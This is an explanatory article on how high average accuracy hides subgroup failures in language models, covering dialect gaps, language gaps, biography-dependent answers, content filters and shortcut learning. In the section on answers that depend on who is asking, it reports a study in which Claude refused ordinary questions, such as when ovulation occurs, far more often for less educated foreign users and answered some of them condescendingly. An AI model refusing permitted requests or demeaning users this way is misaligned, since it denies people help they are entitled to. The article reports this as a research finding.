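# Subgroup failures behind high average accuracy in language models, and why more data often leaves them in place

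## Average accuracy and what it leaves out

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use these models to answer questions, translate, sort messages or judge whether a review is favorable. Developers usually summarize a model's quality with one figure, its accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right. A model with high accuracy can still fail repeatedly on one kind of input, such as sentences with a rare verb form, or for one group of people, such as speakers of a dialect.

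He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, put the problem in two parts. Models that are accurate overall often fail systematically on particular subgroups of their inputs. Collecting more data may not help, because users may not know that a weak subgroup exists, and because its examples can be as scarce in the new data as they were in the old. (Their own remedy was to generate examples for the subgroups they found.)

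### How a model gets its score

Much of the research on subgroup failures concerns classification, the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives two standard examples, deciding whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive or negative. The developer starts with a training set, a collection of texts already labeled with the correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Chatbots loosely fit this scheme too because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, predicting the next word amounts to classification in which every word is a class.

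A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some labeled data back. They use a validation set to choose between versions and settings, and a test set for one measurement at the end. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) explains that a developer who tries many settings and keeps whichever does best on the test set has tuned the system to that set, and that accuracy on new text will be much lower. The same problem can arise when people test a finished model and adjust only the wording of their prompts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments that work on AI testing, advises them to adjust prompts on one part of the questions and report the score on another part, typically 20–30% of the items.

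A benchmark is a test set that many developers share to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes as 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice tests are often scored without having the model write anything. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable option as the answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) scores general-knowledge questions this way. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, so a score of 40% is only 15 points above guessing. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also computes the probability of each option without the question, which makes it possible to correct for phrases that are likely regardless of the question.

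Models can often pick the right option in popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes hiding the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. For tasks with many acceptable answers, evaluators often have a second model grade the response against a written list of criteria.

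These methods can disagree about which model is better, but most of them produce the same kind of number. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, evaluators often report a single metric, the proportion of correct outputs across all items. Aggregate accuracy is this proportion, not broken down by kind of input or user.

### The average as a weighted sum

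Suppose every item in a test set belongs to exactly one of several subgroups, where a subgroup is any set of inputs that share some property. Then

aggregate accuracy = the sum, over all subgroups, of (share of the test set × accuracy on the subgroup)

Average accuracy is the total number of correct answers divided by the number of test items, so each subgroup's accuracy is weighted by its share of the items. A subgroup with 200 items and 60% accuracy, for example, contributes 120 correct answers to the total.

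Here is an invented case. A test has 10,000 items, of which 200 belong to a subgroup that the model handles badly.

| | Items | Accuracy | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subgroup | 200 | 60% | 80 | 16.9% |
| All other items | 9,800 | 96% | 392 | 83.1% |
| Whole test | 10,000 | 95.3% | 472 | 100% |

The aggregate accuracy is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 60%, or 95.3%. If accuracy on the subgroup falls from 60% to 40%, the average drops to 94.9%, a loss of 0.4 points. If the 10,000 items are a random draw from all the questions of their kind, the average has a margin of error of about ±0.4 points, so a reader could easily attribute the whole drop to chance. Even a model that got every item in the subgroup wrong would score 94.1%.

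Average accuracy can even rise while accuracy on the subgroup falls. Suppose a new version of the model improves from 96% to 96.5% on the other items but drops to 40% on the subgroup. Its average rises to 95.4%. A developer who chose between the two versions by average accuracy would pick the new one, and its users in the subgroup would see 50% more errors than before.

A subgroup of 2% is realistic. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the ten weak clusters they worked on averaged 88 examples each, or 1.8% of the 4,908 examples kept for evaluation. They think this is probably why large gains inside the clusters barely changed the overall score, so average accuracy can hide improvements as well as failures.

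The weights in the formula describe the test set, which may not match the people who will use the model. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) points out that average accuracy is more sensitive to mistakes on majority groups because the test samples those groups more often. *ProME* (2026) adds that the proportions of the groups can change once a model is in use, even if nothing changes inside any group. If 30% of the inputs came from the weak subgroup, the invented model's accuracy would be 85.2% overall, but still 60% for someone whose messages all fall in that subgroup.

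### Measures for a single subgroup

The most direct alternative is worst-group accuracy, which *Change is Hard* (2023) defines as the lowest accuracy on any subgroup in the test set. In the example it is 60%. The measure became common in research on models that do well on average but "consistently fail" on atypical groups, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) puts it. One language model in that paper had an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst of six groups. *Change is Hard* also reports adjusted accuracy, which gives every subgroup equal weight. For the invented model that would be 78%, halfway between 96% and 60%.

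A performance gap is the difference in accuracy, or in error, between a subgroup and a comparison group, which has to be stated. In the example, the gap is 36 points against all other items and 35.3 against the whole test. The choice of comparison hardly matters there, but it matters a lot when the subgroup is large. If half of the test had 60% accuracy and the other half 96%, the gap would be 36 points against the other half but only 18 against the average, because the weaker half lowers the average.

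The disparity ratio measures how concentrated errors are in a subgroup. Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, defines it as the subgroup's share of the errors divided by its share of the data, so a value above 1 means the subgroup has more than its proportional share of errors. In the example, 2% of the data accounts for 80 of the 472 errors (16.9%), which gives a ratio of about 8.5. When both shares come from the same test, the ratio equals the subgroup's error rate divided by the overall error rate (40% over 4.72%).

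That second form can rise even when the model does no worse on the subgroup. If accuracy improved to 99% on all other items and stayed the same on the subgroup, the ratio would jump from 8.5 to about 22. If the model were equally bad at everything, the ratio would be 1. The ratio measures how concentrated the errors are, so readers also need the plain error rate to know how often the model is wrong.

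NAAIMES suggests reporting mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It calls summary figures such as the mean insufficient on their own.

Subgroup figures are less certain because they rest on fewer items. With 200 items, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of about 7 points either way. With 30 items the margin is closer to 18 points, wide enough to fit almost any conclusion. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with AI systems that stand in for human survey respondents, likewise holds that a subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. A larger sample does not solve every problem. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, regard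 testing subgroup by subgroup as critical for judging fairness, but they warn that the comparison may be invalid when the process that produced the data has made the sample unrepresentative.

### Systematic and random error

Every model makes mistakes, so one mistake on a dialect or a verb form is not enough to show a weakness there. *Do It Right!* distinguishes systematic errors from random ones by their causes. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a term missing from the system's dictionary or a sentence structure that the classifier always misreads, so one repair can remove many of them. Random errors, such as those on novel misspellings or highly ambiguous phrases, have no common cause, and patching them one by one tends to cause problems elsewhere. The guide treats content invented by a language model as a third category, because neither a missing rule nor an unusual input explains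 it.

Causes are hard to observe in a large model, so in practice the evidence is statistical. If errors were unrelated to subgroup, a subgroup with 2% of the data should have about 2% of the 472 errors, or nine or ten. The invented model makes 80 errors in that subgroup. Zhang uses an exact binomial test, a formal version of this check, on a small class of Japanese verbs and can rule out an even spread of errors.

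The check works for a subgroup chosen beforehand, but it is much weaker for one picked because its results looked bad. Splitting the 10,000 items at random into 100 groups of 100 would leave around two groups with an error rate of 10% or more, over twice the average, by chance alone. With fresh items, the error rate in those groups would be about 5%, because the members of a random group have nothing in common. A systematic failure is therefore an error rate on a subgroup that stays well above the average on *fresh* examples of that subgroup.

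A model's answers are also partly random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. NIST separates this inconsistency from differences between questions. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any given question, but their performance varied more from question to question. The same average can therefore come from errors that recur on certain questions or from errors that fall on different questions from one attempt to the next. Only recurring errors help identify a weak subgroup.

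### Kinds of subgroup, and how they overlap

Some subgroups are social: they consist of people, or texts by or about people, who might share a dialect, language or gender. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses the term disparate performance for systematically unequal results across such populations. Other subgroups are structural, such as a verb class, a sentence pattern or a topic. Zhang borrows the disparity ratio from fairness research to compare verb classes, but notes that these are structural, not social. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of subgroup, but they differ in who bears the errors. The two kinds can also overlap, since a grammatical construction that is rare in a test set may be common in somebody's dialect.

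A related term is "slice", which means a subset of a dataset that evaluators examine separately. *Domino* (2022) observes that the important slices often have no label in the data, so evaluators have to find them before they can compute a model's accuracy on them.

One item also belongs to many subgroups. In an example from He and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the first sentence is "Pray be seated, mademoiselle" and the second asks everyone to be seated. The pair belongs with examples that mix languages and with examples that generalize from one person to everyone. If a model gets it wrong, the error counts against both subgroups, and we can't tell from that item alone which property caused it.

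The weighted sum of subgroup accuracies equals overall accuracy only when every item belongs to exactly one subgroup. Because subgroups can overlap, evaluators have to divide the test set separately for each property. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), which studies models that work with tables of data, does this for one attribute at a time. It divides the test set into four groups by the attribute and the correct label, takes the lowest of the four accuracies, and then averages these lowest accuracies over all the attributes. This average can still hide one very weak group.

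Dividing by every combination of properties would avoid that, but ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, and a test of 10,000 items would have fewer than ten items for each on average. Evaluators therefore have to choose which subgroups to measure, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among those subgroups. The 200 items in the invented subgroup might consist of 100 on which the model scores 90% and 100 on which it scores 30%. The reported worst-group accuracy would still be 60% unless evaluators split them.

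## Measured failures in language systems

### A small class of Japanese verbs

Many Japanese verbs that end in *-eru* form the past tense by replacing *ru* with *ta*, so *taberu* (to eat) becomes *tabeta*. A few dozen verbs with the same ending also double the *t*, so *shaberu* (to chat) becomes *shabetta*. Zhang trained two small neural networks to produce past-tense forms. The *shaberu* class made up 37 of the 3,958 verbs in the data (0.9%) but accounted for 30% of one network's errors and 43% of the other's.

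Both networks, PGT and LST, work character by character. PGT can copy characters from the verb in its input. LST's training and test sets never share a verb. Zhang trained each network five times from different random starting points, using 80% of the verbs for training and 10% for the final test. Average accuracy was about 97% for both. Over the five runs, PGT made 53 errors, 16 of them in the *shaberu* class, and LST made 51, with 22 in that class. Usually the network left out the doubled consonant. The disparity ratios for the class were about 34 for PGT and 48 for LST. A larger class of irregular verbs, which double the consonant after an *i*, had ratios of about 8 and 4, and the ratios for regular verbs were below 1.

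It is less clear how often the networks fail on a *shaberu* verb. Zhang plots error rates of 43% and 60%, which equal 16/37 and 22/37. The numerators are total errors over five test runs, but the denominator is the number of such verbs in the whole dataset. A test set with a tenth of the data should contain about four of them, or 18 to 19 over five runs, so the true error rates were probably higher than the plotted ones. Zhang's significance test also treats all errors as independent, although a network can miss the same verb in several runs. Neither problem comes close to explaining an excess this large.

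Zhang also claims that the *shaberu* class makes it harder for the networks to learn other verbs, and bases this on retraining runs that each left out some of the verbs. The error counts below follow from the reported accuracies and a test set of about 396 verbs.

| Verbs left out | Number left out | PGT accuracy (errors) | LST accuracy (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.98% (8) | 97.73% (9) |
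| *Shaberu* class | 37 | 98.98% (4) | 99.75% (1) |
| All irregular verbs | 157 | 98.95% (4) | 98.95% (4) |
| Only *iku* (to go) | 1 | 98.74% (5) | 98.74% (5) |
| *Shaberu* class and *iku* | 38 | 98.47% (6) | 98.73% (5) |

Leaving out the *shaberu* class gave the best result for both networks. But Zhang removed the class from the test set as well as the training set, so accuracy would have risen even if the networks had learned the other verbs no better. LST averaged 4.4 errors per run in this class, so dropping those verbs from the test would by itself cut its nine errors to about five.

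That leaves about four errors to explain, and LST improved by the same amount when Zhang removed only the verb *iku*, which neither network had gotten wrong. Removing *iku* along with the *shaberu* class gave a worse result than removing the class alone. Zhang ran each condition only once, and differences of this size look like ordinary variation between runs. Most of PGT's gain came from removing test verbs it had gotten wrong. The results are therefore good evidence that the errors are concentrated, but not that other verbs are harmed. To test for that harm, Zhang would have to score every condition on the same remaining verbs and repeat it with several random starting points.

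### Reasoning questions in two dialects

Comparing dialects is harder because people who speak differently may also ask different things. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by presenting the same questions in two dialects. They hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has around 33 million speakers, to rewrite 1,216 questions from existing tests of programming, math, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural. People who don't speak the dialect then checked, with help from a language model, that the new versions kept every number and condition. Each question in the resulting benchmark, ReDial, has the same correct answer in both dialects.

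In late 2024, the tested models averaged 59.7% on the standard English questions and 52.9% on the African American Vernacular English (AAVE) versions. Every model did worse overall in AAVE, and the drop was statistically significant for all except Llama-3-8B, which went from 48.9% to 48.0%.

The gap was uneven across tasks. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 83.2% to 71.6% in AAVE, and about four fifths of the extra failures came from planning questions, which ask how long a job takes when some of its steps can run at the same time. Its score on those fell from 78% to 31%. When told to reason step by step, it answered 66% of the AAVE planning questions correctly, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. Without that instruction, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on programming questions in AAVE than in Standard English.

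The models may do worse on AAVE because it is less familiar to them. Lin and colleagues used perplexity to measure this. Perplexity is higher when a model gives the words of a text lower probability. They added typing errors to the standard questions until the perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions. The two larger models still did better on the misspelled questions than on AAVE of similar perplexity. Inserting AAVE grammar by rule also lowered scores, but by less than the human rewrites did. The models did better when asked to rephrase each question in standard English before answering, but they still scored lower than on the original standard versions.

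These controls do not fully separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewriting. One person rewrote each question and another checked how natural it sounded, and some rewrites may be less clear than the originals. Turning a formal exam question into everyday speech also changes its formality as well as its dialect, so informal rewrites in standard English would be a closer comparison.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test on newer models. Yang repaired faulty questions in ReDial, removed duplicates and made them all multiple choice, which left 1,200 pairs. All eight models scored lower in AAVE, whether or not they reasoned step by step. The table gives some results from both tests.

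| Test | Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o, direct question | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| | GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| | o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| | Llama-3-8B, direct question | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| Yang, all step by step | GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| | GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
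| | Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5's error rate rose 3.1 points, from 8.9% in standard English to 12.0% in AAVE, so it made about a third more errors in AAVE. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Yang changed the questions and their format. The newer test also had exceptions, such as Qwen-3 8B, which got 74.7% of the planning questions right in AAVE and 68.9% in standard English.

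### Looking for the source of the dialect gap

Yang then examined several stages of building and running a model, beginning with tokenization. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The word "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" takes three. In a collection of tweets with standard English rewrites, the AAVE versions needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. In a second collection, which used rules to generate the dialects, AAVE, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than standard English, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

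To see whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap, Yang gave nine models the questions one character at a time, so that neither dialect had an advantage from having more of its words on the list. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Models were also more uncertain about the next token in AAVE in 93% of the pairs, under both kinds of tokenization. (Yang's introduction says that character tokens narrowed the gap on the input side, but the detailed results show no consistent narrowing.)

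The change affected only how the models received the questions, after they had already been trained on text with ordinary tokens. If a model's training data contained little AAVE, spelling the words out will not make up for that. So the experiment shows that splitting words into tokens at the moment of use doesn't explain the gap, but it does not rule out an effect of tokenization during training. Testing that would require training comparable models on characters from the start, and Yang trained no models.

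Yang also compared gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust a model's parameters to make it predict a given text better. The standard and AAVE versions of the same question had an average gradient similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 between unrelated questions in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters in a standard question had about the same effect as switching it to AAVE, giving a similarity of 0.36.

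These data don't establish Yang's claim that AAVE is harder for models to learn from. A gradient reflects every token in a text, including spelling and small grammatical words, and two questions in the same dialect share many of these. A different gradient could therefore mean only that the model would learn something about the dialect. Gradient similarity was also almost unrelated to whether models answered both versions correctly. A result from the same experiment that is easier to interpret is that the models predicted AAVE less well. On a geometric average, they gave the actual next token a little over half the probability they gave it in standard English.

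Reward models showed no consistent penalty for AAVE. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during the later part of its training, and the scores steer the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. Yang gave ten reward models both versions of each question, followed by the same correct answer. Eight gave the two versions different average scores, but the effects were small and their direction varied across models and tasks. Programming questions scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning questions scored higher in AAVE. Yang also scored individual tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and tokens found only in the dialect texts scored higher. This is weak evidence about dialect, because it compares words such as "wanna" with words such as "Calculate".

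Finally, Yang compared the models' internal states as they processed questions. A simple classifier could identify the dialect with over 99% accuracy from the state just before the answer. Distinguishing dialects is not a fault in itself, and the states for paired texts were more similar than those for nearly all the typing errors and translations used for comparison. Yet AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while no typing error or translation lowered it by more than 1.2.

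Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. There is a clear gap in prediction and accuracy, but the results for reward models are mixed. Yang acknowledges that, without training experiments, the evidence can't show at what point the gap arises.

### Accents and election questions in Spanish

Users of speech models also differ in accent, but some tests found almost no gap in accuracy between accents. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that the speech model *Voxtral* answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of English multiple-choice questions correctly for speakers with American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 5.25 points.

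*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) looked at the quality of advice that speech models give. When a language model ranked the responses, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English in the pooled results, but there was some variation between models. LFM2-Audio, for example, gave its most helpful answers to a Southern British accent and its least helpful to an Eastern European one.

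Changing the language had a much larger effect in a test of election information. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots 15 practical questions for each of ten US states, on matters such as registration and voting by mail (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a 2026 report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue). In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

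Most of the difference came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose less, from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5 dropped from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61% to 38%. When questions contained false claims about elections, the models rejected the claims at similar rates in both languages.

The researchers asked each question only once, so the figures for individual models are rough. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made the questions harder than usual. An earlier test, before the 2024 election, also found most models less accurate in Spanish. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that GPT-4 and Gemini were about as accurate in both languages, while Mixtral, Llama and Claude had the widest gaps.

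### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model may also answer the same question differently after learning something about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short autobiography before each question without changing the question. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions.

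The main set of biographies described four invented people. Two were scientists, one a native English speaker from Boston and the other from Mumbai. The other two had little schooling and came from a small town in Texas and a village in Russia. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated people and for the non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's slight drop for less educated users was not significant.

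In another experiment, the researchers changed education and country but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| US, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iran, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| US, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
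| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian, although low education or Iranian origin alone made only a small difference. Llama lost accuracy with every biography, about as much for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, which suggests that the extra text itself confused the smaller model. But on the misconception questions, Llama did better with these biographies than without one.

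Part of Claude's loss in accuracy came from refusals, which count as failures to answer correctly. Across the study, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. The other two models refused less than 2% in both cases. For instance, Claude refused to tell one of these users on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for others. The researchers reviewed the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

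Some of the published responses suggest another explanation, which is that the model may be playing the person in the biography instead of answering that person. In one, Claude writes in broken English that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The biographies make this more likely because they are caricatures, written mostly by a language model, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the results. Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information. The findings apply only to three models from 2023 and 2024, and they differ a great deal among them.

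### False alarms and missed hate speech

A content filter can flag a harmless message or let a hateful one through. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both errors in eleven languages. It compared a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to recognize unsafe content.

The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose cases native speakers wrote or validated. One set contains harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote an insult to object to it. The other contains hateful sentences with no slur, swearword or explicit insult. The table shows three of the systems in five of the languages, giving the share of harmless sentences flagged and then the share of hateful sentences missed.

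| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% / 62.9% | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% |
| Polish | 13.6% / 85.0% | 31.1% / 18.6% | 63.9% / 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

All three systems miss more hate speech in Hindi than in any other language, except that the word list does equally badly in Arabic. False alarms alone would hide this, because by that measure Hindi speakers would appear to get the best treatment. The word list flags nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, while the test sentences use Latin letters, as many people do online. The script isn't an obstacle for every system, since the toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the Hindi cases.

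Making a filter stricter catches more hateful sentences but also flags more harmless ones. To measure how well a system separates the two regardless of strictness, Sabadin and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but Arabic only rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi stayed at 0.54. Native speakers could usually tell the sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

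A system tested in eleven languages will do worse in some than in others by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of 9.2 points, on average, between the best and the worst. They therefore shuffled the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce in their own data. For false alarms, the gap was 11.2 points for the larger Qwen3Guard and 12.3 for PolyGuard, and chance alone would give 11.6 and 12.6. These results give no evidence that either model raises false alarms more often in some languages than in others. The gaps in missed hate speech were 68.6 and 39.3 points, far more than the 23.5 and 12.7 expected by chance.

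This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that Arabic is the language in which PolyGuard both flags the most harmless speech and gives poor protection. The finding of poor protection holds, but the higher rate of false alarms could be due to chance.

Accuracy on harmless sentences can also vary sharply within one language. In earlier HateCheck results that Sabadin and colleagues cite, four English systems correctly classified as harmless only about 18% to 40% of sentences in which people use a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. An overall false-alarm rate would hide this difference, and the extra errors mostly affect the communities that the slurs target.

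The tests have limits. The sentences follow templates, with only about 20 for the hateful set in each language, and the language versions are not translations of each other, so some may have harder cases. The guard models are mainly meant to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three authors have ties to a company that develops moderation software based on behavior instead of vocabulary, which gives them an interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on wording.

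## How training for the average produces weak subgroups

### The usual objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower a quantity called the loss. For one example, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 22% gives about 1.5. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest mean loss over all n training examples:

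minimize over θ: (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here x is an input, y is its label, and ℓ is the loss. Every example has the same weight, so a subgroup's influence depends on its share of the training set, called its allocation.

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 examples, 50 come from one subgroup, and a model can follow either of two rules.

| | Mean loss, 950 other examples | Mean loss, 50 subgroup examples | Mean loss, all examples |
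|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Rule B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Rule A is much worse for the subgroup but has the lower mean loss. Compared with rule B, its loss is 1.10 higher on each of the 50 subgroup examples and 0.10 lower on each of the other 950. Rule B would have the lower mean only if the subgroup made up more than about 8% of the training set. With a million examples in the same proportions, rule A would still have the lower mean.

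The same arithmetic applies when a language model learns to predict the next token, since every token counts as one example. A dialect that makes up 1% of the tokens has 1% of the weight in the mean loss.

This example assumes that the model can't do well on both parts of the data. Large networks often can, at least on the examples they train on. Sagawa and colleagues reported that BERT, an early pretrained language model, had a worst-group accuracy of 99.9% on its training examples but only 65.7% on new ones. A low training loss in every group is therefore not enough, because accuracy on new examples also depends on what the model relies on to fit the training data.

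### Shortcuts

In that experiment, BERT classified sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Crowdworkers produced the pairs, and their contradictions often contain *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. For example, an easy way to contradict "The museum opens on Sundays" is to write "The museum never opens on Sundays."

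A model that raises the probability of "contradiction" whenever it sees one of these words lowers its loss on many training pairs without comparing the two sentences. The word is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label for most training examples but not for some subgroup. It misleads the model on a pair such as "The shop was empty" and "There was nobody in the shop", where the second sentence follows from the first. Few pairs like this appear in training, so they add little to the mean loss. A large model can also memorize them individually and keep using the shortcut on new pairs.

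*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of ordinary training on each combination of label and negation. The average was 82.4%.

| Correct label | With a negation word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 94.5% | 77.0% |
| Entailment | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| Neutral | 67.9% | 81.8% |

The model was more accurate on pairs with a negation word when the answer was "contradiction" and less accurate when it was anything else, as one would expect if it used the shortcut. Accuracy also suffered on contradictions without a negation word, which are not rare. Entailments with a negation word are the rarest group, at only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, yet the model did better on them than on neutral pairs with a negation word.

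A shortcut can also improve a model's test score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regularized form of linear regression, that relying on a shortcut can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data. Most test sets do, because developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets. A developer who looks only at the average may see the shortcut as an improvement.

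The names of social groups can act as shortcuts too. CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that includes a version of these data, explains that classifiers trained on biased data can learn to associate certain identities with toxicity. They may then flag harmless comments that mention those identities. One non-toxic comment in the collection reads, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?"

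Evaluators usually divide each identity's comments into toxic and non-toxic ones, which makes 16 groups, and report the lowest group accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 92.6% accuracy on average but 57.4% in the worst group. A model from *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. It classified only 44.0% of them correctly and flagged the rest as toxic. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

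### Subgroups that are harder to learn

A subgroup can be weak even when it isn't rare and no shortcut is involved. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs. Each race, as perceived by annotators, had the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages. They first trained a separate network on each group to see how difficult it was by itself, then trained one network on all the groups together.

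The combined network did worst on people whom annotators had marked as Black. The gap between this group and each other group was, with one exception, larger than the gap between the separately trained networks. Bell and Sagun attribute this to networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first, at the expense of groups that need more complex ones.

They also measured the effect on artificial tasks built from small photographs. Combined training multiplied the gap by 1.19 (±0.12) for one widely used network. It shrank the gap to 0.84 of its original size for a much simpler network, but that network was poor at the task overall. The effect is modest and these experiments involve only images, but they show that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. In the age task, adding about 60% more photographs of the weak group narrowed its gaps, and did so more effectively than doubling the weight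 of the group's existing photographs.

### Larger models and memorized exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger networks relied more on shortcuts than smaller ones on two image datasets. In one, networks had to tell blond celebrities from others. Few of the blond people were men, so gender worked as a shortcut. Even with extra weight on rare groups in training, networks large enough to fit every training photograph had error rates above 60% in the worst group, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network. On average, the larger networks made fewer errors than the smallest one.

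Their explanation is that large networks fit the training data in whichever way requires the least memorization. They tested it in a simulation with 3,000 training examples, of which 90% followed the shortcut. A model that used the shortcut had to memorize only the 300 exceptions. The real signal was noisy enough that even the best rule based on it would misclassify about 16% of the examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorize around 480. When only half of the examples followed the shortcut, larger models did better in the worst group as well.

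This suggests discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, though that seems wasteful. For hair color, this left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had an error rate of 15.1% in the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best small network trained on all the data had error rates of 25.6% and 11.3%.

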